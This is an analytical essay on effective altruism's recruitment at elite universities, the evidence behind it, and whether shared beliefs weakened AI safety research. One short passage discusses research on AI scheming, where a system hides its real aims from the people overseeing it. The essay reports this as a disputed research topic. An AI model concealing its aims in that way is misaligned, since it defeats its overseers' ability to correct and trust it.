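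Class is different, because recruiting so heavily from Oxbridge magnified the universities' existing skew towards private schools. In the worked example, suppose that 29% of the Oxbridge students went to private school, as at Cambridge in 2024, and 10% of the students elsewhere, which is a guess. If jobs went evenly to all 100,000 students, about 11% of the people hired would be privately educated. With Oxbridge taking 68% of the jobs, the figure is 23%, roughly double. That is still well below the 36% in Britain's most influential jobs, and the share would probably be lower still in a field that hired mainly computer scientists.

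The universities contributed least to the similarity of outlook. Most respondents to the EA Survey are consequentialists, but admissions tutors do not select for moral theory and a mathematics degree does not teach it. People who already thought that way were more likely to join, they brought friends, and everyone read the same articles. Asking the members of a course for their views on the first and last evenings would show how many of them the reading had persuaded.

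## Was recruiting at a few universities efficient?

CEA deliberately recruited mostly at a few universities, and it published its reasons. It argued, in essence, that a year of an organiser's time does more good at Oxford than at Leeds or Sheffield. CEA had decent evidence that its campus work changed some careers, but much weaker evidence for this comparison, which is what matters to anyone who objects to the route's social narrowness.

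### The organisers' case

In mid-2021 CEA limited its salary grants for student organisers to 17 focus universities. Thirteen were American, one was in Hong Kong, and three were British (Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics). CEA chose them mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to rankings, to regions whose influence was growing fast, and to the existing student group. Groups elsewhere could still get money for books and events, and their organisers could ask a separate fund for a salary.

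That autumn CEA advertised for full-time "campus specialists" at those universities, starting at £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain for someone with no work experience. It argued that problems such as existential risk need more talented, ambitious and altruistic people working on them full-time, and that hundreds of thousands of such people study at the world's top universities. They are at an age when they think hard about what matters to them, and most will never again seriously consider so many careers. An organiser who reaches them then may change what several of them do for a living. A recent graduate of the same university is well placed to do this because she already knows which professors are friendly and which posters will bring people to events.

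The funders agreed. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, told CEA that she knew of nowhere else with so many extremely gifted and soon-to-be-influential people at the critical age. She generally advised strong organisers to keep organising, even if they could instead take a job that would let them donate more than $500,000 a year.

CEA's best evidence came from Stanford. The student group there in 2015 included several people who later became prominent in the movement. They graduated and moved away, and the group went quiet in 2016. For a few years it had one active member and drew nobody new into deep involvement. The university and its students had hardly changed, so the loss of the organisers looks like the cause. But some Stanford students may have found the movement by other means in those years, and CEA accepted that some of the people its organisers recruited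 would have found it anyway.

CEA also had few staff, and it wanted to try intensive support on a small number of groups before extending it to others. A charity that can support perhaps twenty groups properly has to choose which ones, and past results are a sensible criterion.

### What the 2020 survey measured

The past results came largely from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend newcomers whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good over the long run. The test was whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to stop the newcomer being barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, offered each of them $200, and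 got 217 replies.

Respondents marked how much each of 34 possible influences, including charities, books, websites and local groups, had helped or hindered them in doing good. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with the matching negative scores for hindrance. Somebody who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed the average, 1. In a second version, Open Philanthropy multiplied each person's points by a weight, its advisers' guess at how valuable that person's career would be. If two respondents with weights of 50 and 5 both say a group helped them a lot, the first adds 500 points to the group's total and the second adds 50.

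Of the 217 people, 155 had dealt with a local group, and together they named 66 groups. Open Philanthropy published the share of points that went to each of several overlapping sets of groups. Subtracting one set's share from another's gives the following breakdown.

| Groups | Share of points | Share weighted by career value |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
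| The other universities in the world's top 15 | 12% | 8% |
| Universities outside the top 15 | 8% | 15% |
| City, national and other groups | 36% | 24% |

The first row is the source of the claim, which CEA repeated in its advertisement, that four universities accounted for 40 to 55% of the effect of all groups. The next two rows weaken the case for choosing universities by their standing. Groups at universities outside the top 15 got nearly twice as many weighted points in total as groups at the other eleven universities in the top 15. This is partly because the University of California, Berkeley, missed the top 15 on the rankings Open Philanthropy used. Moving it up makes the two rows 12% and 11%. There are far more universities outside the top 15 than inside it, so the average group there still got fewer points. But the evidence favours four particular groups, and it gives little support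 for favouring Yale, Princeton or the LSE.

It is also only a share of the credit given to local groups. Local groups counted as one of 34 influences, none of which got more than 10% of the points, so the four groups together got at most about 5%. Groups did better when Open Philanthropy asked people, before showing them the list, what had mattered most in their lives. In the weighted results from that question, groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy advised giving the different measures about equal weight, which seems right, since a person who has just read a list of charities may give points to the ones she likes.

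### Whom the funder asked

About 16% of respondents, some 35 people, had a first degree from Oxford or Cambridge, double the 7.7% that Rethink Charity found across the whole movement in 2019. Open Philanthropy gives the figure as "8% for both Oxford and Cambridge", which could mean 8% each or 8% together. It must mean 8% each, because Open Philanthropy also says that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely as an Oxbridge one to end up in the survey. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and accounted for 7% of respondents' first degrees, while the two British universities had about 12,000 undergraduates each. The MIT rate is therefore 2.3 times the Oxbridge rate if the figure is 8% each, and 4.7 times if it is 8% together.

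The gap is wider for top universities in general. About 44% of these respondents had taken a first degree at one of the world's top 15, compared with roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. An organiser would say that the most valuable people come disproportionately from the best universities. A sceptic would reply that well-connected people name newcomers they have met, and that in this movement they will have met many of them through Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. Both are probably right to some extent, but the survey can't show how much each explains the gap, because Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, weighted them and funded many of the groups they were rating. It acknowledged that it expected to have missed many people its advisers did not know, and that some advisers worked for organisations on the list.

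The four groups had other advantages. They were older than most. Most of the influence that respondents described dates from 2015 to 2018, and some groups at other top universities began only in 2016 or later. In mid-2021 Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were also the only four of the 17 focus universities whose groups already held one of CEA's organiser grants. The grants may have followed success rather than caused it, but the groups being compared still differed in age and funding. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they praised. Running a society benefits the person who runs it, but that is little evidence that it benefits ordinary members.

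MIT undergraduates were twice as likely as Oxbridge ones to be among the respondents, yet the four groups received the vast majority of the points that went to the top 15 universities, so MIT's group can't have received many. Rose saw this as a missed opportunity. It could equally mean that students with the right interests enter the field without much help from a group, in which case the groups at Oxford and Cambridge were recruiting people who would have entered it anyway.

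Another large limitation, Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways*, is that nearly all the respondents were successes. People who came to two meetings and never returned are missing, as are people who never heard of the movement. A reader made a similar complaint about CEA's advertisement, which had listed former organisers with good jobs in the movement as proof that organising builds a career. The reader pointed out that CEA had not counted the organisers who got nothing out of it, and CEA agreed that it should have been more careful.

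On average, respondents had first met these ideas at 20, which fits the claim that university is the right time. But when Open Philanthropy asked them what age would have been best, the average answer was 16, an age when future students of Oxford and Sheffield are often still in the same classrooms.

### The eighty-million-dollar sum

CEA also estimated that a year of organising was worth around $80 million, before allowing for people who would have joined anyway. It assumed that an organiser helps to recruit ten people a year, each of whom produces $2 million of value a year for 40 years. It applied a discount rate of 20%, so a dollar next year counts as about 83 cents today (1 ÷ 1.2).

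The inputs give a slightly higher figure than CEA's. Ten recruits produce $20 million a year. At a 20% discount rate, a dollar a year for 40 years is worth (1 − 1/1.2⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2, or about $5 today, so the total is $100 million. CEA may have assumed that the value starts a year later, which lowers the total to $83 million.

| Change to CEA's assumptions | Value of one year's ten recruits |
|---|---|
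| None | $100 million |
| The value starts a year later | $83 million |
| Careers last 20 years instead of 40 | $97 million |
| Discount rate of 10% instead of 20% | $196 million |
| Each recruit produces $200,000 a year | $10 million |
| Each recruit produces $20,000 a year | $1 million |

Career length hardly affects the result, because at a 20% discount rate about five-sixths of the value comes in the first ten years. The result is $2 million multiplied by 50. CEA based its figure on what it called a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours of the value of someone in one of the most impactful roles, and applied it to all ten recruits as if each would get such a role.

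The figure of ten is also generous. According to CEA's note, a top campus produced eight to ten in a year, and CEA planned a team of full-time staff for each campus, so one organiser should get credit for only part of that. CEA also thought the figure would be several times smaller after allowing for people who would have joined anyway.

Even so, the case for doing campus work at all survives much of this. Suppose three organisers share the ten recruits, only a quarter of the recruits would not have joined otherwise, and each organiser costs $200,000 a year including travel and events. (Those are guesses, and the last is probably high.) The work then pays for itself if each recruit produces about $48,000 of value a year. CEA's $2 million figure could be forty times too high and the programme would still break even. But no such margin can cover the possibility that a recruit's work does nothing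 to prevent a catastrophe, or makes one more likely, and nobody can observe whether it does either.

But the sum doesn't help in choosing between Oxford and Leeds, because the $2 million, the 40 years and the discount rate would be the same for both. The choice depends on how many people an extra organiser recruits at each place, how many of them would not have come otherwise, and whether the recruits from one place do better work than those from the other. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that an extra organiser at Oxford recruits ten people, of whom 30% would not have come otherwise, and one at Leeds recruits four, of whom 75% would not have. Each has added three people to the field. The share who would not have come otherwise could well be higher at Leeds, because a curious student in 2021 was much more likely to hear of effective altruism at Oxford. CEA had no figures for an equally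 well-supported group at an ordinary university, and it doesn't seem to have collected any since.

Recruiting at one university also has diminishing returns. The first full-time organiser at Cambridge probably recruited more people than the third would, so the third should be compared with the first organiser at another university.

### Do credentials predict ability?

If graduates of famous universities did much better work than other people, CEA's policy would look good even if they cost more to recruit. In a comment on *On elitism in EA*, one of the heads of Rethink Priorities doubted that they do, reporting that the organisation had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs and found no noticeable correlation between having a degree from somewhere like Harvard or Oxford and doing well on the test tasks, getting hired or succeeding afterwards.

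A colleague who had seen some of the hiring was surprised. Of the 12 people then listed in the organisation's longtermist team, five came from what the colleague counted as elite universities, and two more were borderline. The colleague reasoned that unless about half the applicants had such degrees, having one must have been correlated with success. The first commenter admitted that nobody had run an analysis, because the organisation did not collect the data. In a quick count, 13 of 41 research and executive staff (32%) had attended one of the world's top 25 universities, as had 5 of the 12 who managed people. The commenter added, "Maybe that's actually undercutting my point".

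Recruiting at a few universities may not have been efficient. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 30% of respondents had attended a top-25 university, close to the 32% of Rethink Priorities' staff who had. If Rethink Priorities' applicants resembled the movement's members, it hired graduates of these universities at about the same rate as other applicants. But the applicants may not have resembled them, and with only 41 staff the comparison could be out by 14 points either way.

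Conclusions about applicants also may not hold for students in general. The most sought-after Oxford graduates have offers from banks, consultancies and technology companies, and many of them never apply to a small charity. Those who do apply might therefore be no better than the other applicants, even if Oxford students are better on average. In that case, an employer can rightly ignore the degree. But an organiser running a stall at freshers' week meets students before this sorting has happened, so their university may still be useful evidence of their ability.

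*On elitism in EA* claims only that time at an elite institution is one of several decent predictors of average competence. One commenter thought it most useful for judging beginners, since a student applying for an internship, unlike someone ten years into a career, has little else to show. Another objected that Oxford and Cambridge select for whether people can afford to go as well as for ability. This commenter cited figures from Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, showing that only 20% of Oxford students had jobs, against 57% nationally, and calculated that the maximum student loan left an Oxford undergraduate £2,000 to £5,000 short each year.

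Better data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares what MATS knew about successful applicants with the marks that mentors later gave them, for three intakes of 55 to 67 fellows. Level of education, a coding test, technical experience and, in the later two intakes, reviewers' scores together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in marks. No single item was a strong predictor in all three. MATS found that the coding test predicted quite well who got in but hardly at all how they then performed.

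MATS did not test whether the university people had attended predicted how well they did. It could also compare only the people it had admitted, who will have been more alike than its applicants, and that weakens any correlation. Still, its reviewers knew far more about each applicant than the name of a university. If they could explain at most a third of the variation, someone who knows only that a student got into Cambridge at 18 should not expect to predict performance well.

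### The able students elsewhere

The other objection applies even if Oxford students are more able on average. Joris, who ran CEA's university groups team when it returned to top universities in 2024, wrote that most of the talented people the movement wants "are just not at these few institutions". The Cambridge admissions figures above are also evidence for this.

Whether it was efficient to recruit at a few universities depends on how recruiting works. Suppose 30% of Oxford's 12,000 undergraduates would make good researchers, and 10% of the 36,000 at some large city university (the percentages and the second university are invented). Each university then has 3,600 suitable students. An organiser who had to pick students at random and talk to them would need three or four conversations to find a suitable one at Oxford and ten at the other, so Oxford would be the better choice. But student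 groups mostly advertise to everyone and see who comes, and many unsuitable students rule themselves out when they see a reading list on expected value and extinction. The effort of finding a good recruit then depends much more on the number of suitable students than on their share of the student body, so the two universities are about equal.

Oxford would still lead on influence, CEA's main criterion. Oxford and Cambridge are the places to meet future ministers, which is a good reason to recruit there for policy work. It is a weaker reason to recruit there for technical research, where the university's name doesn't affect whether a result is correct.

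### From campus specialists to the 2024 pilot

CEA ended the campus specialist programme in 2022, describing the closure as a decision about its own focus and "not a signal about impact". It had been trying to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups at once, and was serving the focus universities least well. In a January 2022 survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and help from other organisations at 5.1. The weekly management calls had been less useful than CEA hoped. CEA also worried that it seemed to own the field, which put others off trying something different.

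CEA was measuring how much organisers liked its help, not how many people they recruited, so the closure is no evidence that recruiting at top universities didn't work. The money moved to Open Philanthropy, whose new fellowship paid student organisers at any university. On paper, at least, a student at Leeds could now apply for the same funds as one at Oxford.

In late 2024 CEA returned to the idea with a pilot giving extra support to ten groups, eight of them American and the other two at Oxford and Cambridge. The LSE is no longer on the list. By June 2027 CEA wants at least ten groups at top universities each to have eight or more people a year taking significant action because of the movement's principles, with at least 50 finishing an introductory course. It reported early on that nearly all the pilot groups had 20 or more sign-ups for that course.

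In 2021 CEA wanted at least a dozen thriving campus centres by 2024, each helping at least eight people a year into important careers, and thought its top campuses were already helping eight to ten. Three years later the goal was again eight, for fewer groups, and CEA described success as matching "Stanford EA in 2020 and Cambridge EA in 2021". Since the universities had not got worse in the meantime, the results seem to have depended heavily on who was running the group, and a good organiser could presumably do well elsewhere too.

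Joris had mixed feelings about the pilot. He found it sad that a small fraction of people have such large opportunities to shape the world, but concluded that if the movement has a chance to persuade some of them, it should take it. He also argued that the pilot added to the help for ordinary groups, which was now in place and reached hundreds of organisers. He estimated that the team had spent about 20% of its time since May on the pilot universities and at least 30% on supporting groups in general, though 20% is a large share for ten universities among hundreds.

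### Recruitment since the AI boom

The most recent defence of spending on recruitment comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles a person's lifetime effect, and that such persuasion works more reliably than one might think. She works on the team that makes these grants, and it gave away over $150 million in 2025.

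Bergal's main evidence is a second survey, from 2023, of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Coefficient Giving asked them to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme that Coefficient Giving was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred people credited a specific project, but this appears to be the same survey, so it should not count as separate evidence. Bergal warns that some respondents came through the organisations under assessment, that respondents knew who was asking, and that most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022.

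The figures are fair evidence that recruitment changes careers. They don't show whether it changes more of them at Cambridge than at Cardiff, because Bergal reports university groups as a single item. They also don't show whether each changed career did good. Some critics think that recruiting people to worry about AI also helped create the leading AI companies and sped up the technology. Bergal replies that anyone who blames recruitment for that should also credit it with the whole movement against catastrophic risks, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. She puts little weight on the extra time that slower progress might have given, and readers who value that time more will find her reply less convincing.

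She also asked some people whose work she rates highly how they got into the field. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read about effective altruism online at 14 and later made friends in the Cambridge group. He expected to go into finance, and says a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to stop agonising and find out what AI safety work was like. Catherine Brewer, now a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before starting at Oxford, and thinks that being around people there who already took AI safety seriously sped things up "by like six months or something".

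On CEA's assumptions, moving a career forward by six months is worth about 9% as much as the whole career, or roughly $900,000 rather than $10 million. Brewer adds that the earlier start led to a useful summer fellowship, so the figure in that case may be higher. The groups at Oxford and Cambridge did a great deal if most recruits are like Nanda, who might have spent his life in finance, but if most are like Brewer, much of what looks like recruitment only moved careers forward.

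Ryan Kidd, now the director of MATS, is also on Bergal's list. He had read about AI at school but didn't expect very capable systems soon until he came back to the idea through effective altruism in about 2020. He helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, which was not on CEA's list of 17.

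## Did shared backgrounds and beliefs weaken the research?

Shared backgrounds and beliefs probably left parts of the field with too little outside criticism, and a few people inside it say they kept quiet for fear of losing funding. There is little evidence either way on whether the research was worse as a result. Much of the argument that it would be came from effective altruists who thought the movement was choosing people for how well they agreed with it.

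### The argument against hiring people who agree

Carla Zoe Cremer argued that shared beliefs weakened the movement's research, in an essay that drew on her experience of it between 2015 and 2020. She objected to using value-alignment as a test of who belongs. She accepted that the test has a purpose. A movement that wants to do the most good with every pound will want colleagues who don't need persuading, and a team that had to keep debating the scientific method would get little done.

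Nobody knows what does the most good, so the effective-altruism movement is bound to make mistakes, and it can recover only if somebody notices them and is listened to. Cremer thought the movement's test of value-alignment kept such people out. She could find no clear definition of the term in the movement's own writing, and thought that in practice it meant accepting enough of the usual methods, priorities, jargon and even diet. People could dispute the details and still pass, but those who disputed the foundations looked like a poor use of everyone's time.

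Cremer argued that the problem grows because a few central institutions hand out the money and jobs, and people move between them, so leaders keep choosing people who think as they do. In her account, members prize intelligence and defer to those with a reputation for it, so anyone who questions a leader's decision risks looking too slow to understand it. People who don't fit leave or never join. She predicted that the movement would accumulate errors it could not correct and would do less good than it hoped.

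She described tendencies she had seen, but said she didn't know how common they were and asked for data. One reader shared her worry about hero worship but disputed her evidence, which included admiring remarks to MacAskill in a public question-and-answer session. The reader thought the people who made them were just being nice.

Some invented numbers show why agreement could matter. Five people review a plan that contains a flaw, and each has a 30% chance of spotting it. If they think independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they think so alike that whatever one misses they all miss, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single reviewer. Real groups fall somewhere in between, depending on how often their members overlook the same things. Even two people from different classes and continents may well miss the same flaws if they learned the subject from one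 reading list.

### Criticism that people keep to themselves

About ten members of the movement, most of them working on existential risk, wrote a long essay in 2023 called *Doing EA Better*. They relied on research into collective intelligence, the study of how well groups solve problems, which they took to show that who belongs to a group and how it shares power matter more than how clever or unbiased each member is. They argued that the movement had focused on training individuals to reason well while its members had become alike and the movement itself hierarchical and closed to outsiders, and they expected this to create blind spots.

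They defined value-alignment more bluntly than Cremer did, as accepting the orthodoxy of the main institutions and funders, which included utilitarianism, longtermism and the habit of giving each danger to humanity its own probability. A person can want to do the most good without believing any of that. They also posted this part of the essay separately, as *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, where they said they had taken some of their proposed reforms from Cremer. The two essays are not fully independent, although the later writers say that each of them had reached most of the criticisms alone before they compared notes.

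They also wrote that, in their experience, the movement welcomes small corrections phrased in its own vocabulary but resists criticism of its foundations or its leading figures. Most of the money comes from a few funders who know one another, so someone with an unwelcome idea will sensibly drop it. They predicted that, as a result, people would not propose some projects or publish some objections. This loss is hard to measure, but the writers' own anonymity is some evidence of it, since most of them depended on precarious grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

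Their main example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors. Before the collapse, someone entered a piece on the dangers of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires in a contest for criticisms of the movement. The writer used a pseudonym because they feared damaging their career, and did not win a prize. Another member posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, received many downvotes and eventually deleted it.

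The group had a warning and ignored it. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the ten quote, concluded that people who overlooked a threat to their own fund should not be trusted to foresee more distant ones. That seems too strong, because Bankman-Fried concealed what he was doing and professional investors with a great deal at stake missed it too. Judging a donor is also a different skill from finding a flaw in an experiment. The episode is better evidence for the complaint that criticism was unwelcome than for any claim about research.

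### How much do they really agree?

Members reply that they argue in public all the time. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers*, which is sympathetic to the movement, notes that good-faith criticism is usually very well received on its forum and mentions a $100,000 incentive for it. The piece on billionaires probably entered that contest, and if so, paying for criticism didn't ensure that anybody acted on it. *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice* lists some of the quarrels, including whether to recommend donations for abortion rights, whether effective altruists should run for office as Republicans, and the old question of which causes come first. But the post's own point is that many members think their values are simply the best ones.

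These quarrels are about the movement's politics and priorities, so they are weak evidence about AI research. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) is more relevant because it draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking over, but the interviewers found more opposition to it than they had expected. The sample is small, but it consists of the people whose agreement is in question.

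Another reply, which Cremer allowed for, is that members agree because the arguments are good. She compared the movement's moral views with those in a survey of professional philosophers, in which 23% leaned towards consequentialism, 25% towards deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 18% towards virtue ethics, which puts good character first. In 2019, four in five effective altruists were consequentialists and 3% leaned towards deontology. Philosophers know the arguments at least as well and remain split, so the arguments alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

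Concern about AI spread well beyond the people whom the movement had selected. Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the field at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the philosophy podcast Overthink that many sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very worried after ChatGPT came out (*Episode 101*). Their friends and moral theory had not changed, but they had seen what the software could do. One would expect this shift if the worry rests on reasons that an outsider can assess.

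### How the ideas travel

Ahmed and four colleagues had by then studied how the field's ideas spread. They began in 2022 by examining the grants made by the FTX Future Fund, the charity Bankman-Fried financed, and then looked at what the AI safety community was producing in four areas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) they describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

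They concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might find the forum through careers advice, take her research question from it, think the question urgent because of a forecast, and win a prize for answering it. Ahmed told Overthink that the people drawn in had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. Many posted research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

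The study describes well how a field could come to share its assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are wrong. It did not test whether the field's forecasts came true or its papers held up. It deliberately left out other communities, so it can't show whether AI ethics researchers, for example, have fewer books in common. It also did not measure members' class or schooling, and the imagined student in its opening is at an American university.

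Agreement may also have been looser than they suggest. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), an interview with Ahmed and others about the work, Ahmed recalled meeting people in clothes with effective-altruist branding who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. She also said some computer science professors had used FTX money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Her language has since become stronger. In the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), the notice of a talk in California, she called the result an "epistemic monoculture". The notice also promised preliminary findings from interviews with people who work on alignment, which should be better evidence of what they believe than their forum posts.

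Ahmed and her colleagues published their criticism of a closed circle in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that she had gathered work about power in AI that was struggling to get published elsewhere. Her co-editor said they had thought hard about how to make the review supportive. Reviewing one another's papers doesn't make the critics wrong, and anyone can check their claims about public forums, but it suggests that small groups with unpopular views tend to do this whatever their politics.

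### Speed against scrutiny

Transformer has made the fullest case that closeness has hurt the research, even though sharing its main funder, Coefficient Giving, with much of the field gave it a reason to be lenient. It argued that a small, homogeneous community puts speed and familiarity first, so its ideas don't get the scrutiny they deserve and research concentrates on a few topics.

One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work by examining their internal parts. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to the field ignored the mainstream conferences, so they kept rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called enthusiasm for the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

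Another criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Transformer quotes researchers who noticed that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. People with that expectation may mistake an odd output for scheming. The researchers compared these authors to the scientists who, fifty years ago, read too much into apes' use of language.

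Duplicated work is a real problem, and some people say they saw it here. The comparison with apes is a warning about a likely bias, which is weaker evidence than an example of a finding that was wrong because of that bias. The comparison also came from researchers who take scheming seriously, and Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, so some of the scrutiny said to be missing came from inside the field.

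Transformer also gives the counterargument. Familiarity saves time, as Altair found when vetting applicants, and time is short if very capable AI may be only a few years off. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers as long in frontier AI as three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also declined so much that overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Forum discussion is often quicker and more careful than peer review.

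This is a good argument for skipping journals, but not for avoiding readers outside the circle. Researchers can post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been reviewed, as quickly as a forum post, and outsiders will read it. Most machine learning researchers already post preprints.

It is hard to say how often outsiders check the field's claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, thinks checking matters more in AI safety than in the rest of AI, because a researcher who calls a system safe is claiming that something will never happen, and a 99.9% success rate may still include the one failure that counts.

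With ten papers and a single coder, the true share could be as high as 28%. A new paper also can't normally cite a replication of itself, which partly explains the zero. A fairer test would be to check the same papers two years later and compare them with papers from another part of machine learning.

The group's closeness once served it well. Until quite recently most academics thought of AI alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, the Montreal professor, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what one feels towards somebody trying to recruit you to their religion. Effective altruists took the problem seriously years before most computer scientists did. Cremer counted trust in fellow members over academic experts among the movement's vices. That habit kept a sound question alive in AI, but the movement's trust in one of its own harmed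 it badly over FTX. Two cases are too few to tell how often relying on the group's judgement turns out well.

### Which harms the papers study

AI ethics researchers, who mostly work on harms such as discrimination, argue that alignment researchers are mainly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. They say these men believe they speak for humanity in general but are badly placed to see harms that fall on other people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) summarise this criticism in *Views on AI aren't binary*, and think some differences in priorities may come from differences in background and privilege. They also warn that the division into ethics and alignment camps is a stereotype, since each camp contains people who disagree with one another and many researchers belong to neither.

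*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,182 safety papers, with the yearly number rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Almost 94% of them relied on automated measurements, and about 1%, roughly 24 papers, studied people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety share hardly changed as the field grew.

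Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, centring it on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and mostly filed work on social bias in language models under ethics. To allow for this, Silva separately coded the language that abstracts used to describe harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the other 251 criticised the field's own safety measures, such as filters that remove toxic language but harm speakers of African American English. Researchers did not describe these harms as safety problems, but they did find them.

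The agenda is narrow in what it studies, but the cause is much less certain. The conferences draw authors from all over the world, few of whom can have come through Oxford or Cambridge, and Silva did not look at authors' backgrounds. More than a third of the safety papers are about interpretability, which has no obvious need for human volunteers. Testing a model on a benchmark is also cheap, and conferences readily accept such work, so researchers from a wider range of social backgrounds might well have published much the same papers.

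In Silva's count, 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with keeping control of untrustworthy systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The field mostly publishes on other things at these conferences, although critics say it is obsessed with catastrophe. Much of the catastrophe work probably appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts, which Silva left out. If so, mainstream reviewers see least of the research that most needs outside scrutiny.

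Ethics researchers also contribute to the separation between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who wrote papers with whom, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety specialists, and ethics specialists had 68.2% of theirs with each other. Ethics researchers came into AI by quite different routes and are nearly as closed, so the Oxbridge route can't be the main reason for the gap. The separation is also only partial, as about half the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

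### Background, knowledge and opinion

*Doing EA Better* relies on the claim that diverse groups think better, which research on teams supports only weakly. Wallrich and colleagues (2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports on team diversity and performance. They distinguished demographic diversity (such as sex, age and ethnicity), job-related diversity (such as training and experience) and cognitive diversity (how people think and what they value). All three correlated with better performance, but the correlations were below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, about 53% of teams with above-average diversity would perform better than average, compared with 47% of other teams.

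The links were somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which include most research, but they were still small. Recruiting people from different schools probably won't help a team find many more errors. There are other good reasons to recruit widely, including fairness.

Differences of opinion may matter more in some settings. Shi and colleagues (2019) studied millions of edits to Wikipedia and found that articles with a balanced mix of left-leaning and right-leaning editors were of higher quality than articles whose editors leaned one way. The effect was clearest for political articles but also held for scientific ones. The mixed teams argued for longer and stuck more closely to the substance. Wikipedia has rules for settling disputes, and without them a mixed team might only have quarrelled. Even so, the finding is a reason for concern about a movement that leans heavily to the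 left.

It also suggests that selecting for value-alignment is riskier than preferring famous universities. Recruiting at Cambridge narrows a team's schooling and, to some extent, its class, but it narrows opinions only indirectly. Employers who test for agreement narrow opinion deliberately, and may do so in a team whose members already have the same training.

Nobody appears to have compared AI safety teams that hired for shared beliefs with teams that didn't. A funder could partly answer the question with a few small grants, by sending the same fifty papers to reviewers inside and outside the field and counting the mistakes each group found.

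## Did a narrow group gain too much say over British AI policy?

In 2023 a small number of people who feared a catastrophe from AI, some of them from effective altruism, had far more say over British AI policy than trade unions or civil rights groups. But the published evidence of the movement's influence covers grants and friendships, and almost none of it covers class or schooling. The government's priorities had also changed within about a year.

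Someone could accept that the Oxbridge route produced able people and sound research and still think it unfair for a group that resembles so few of the public to set public priorities alone.

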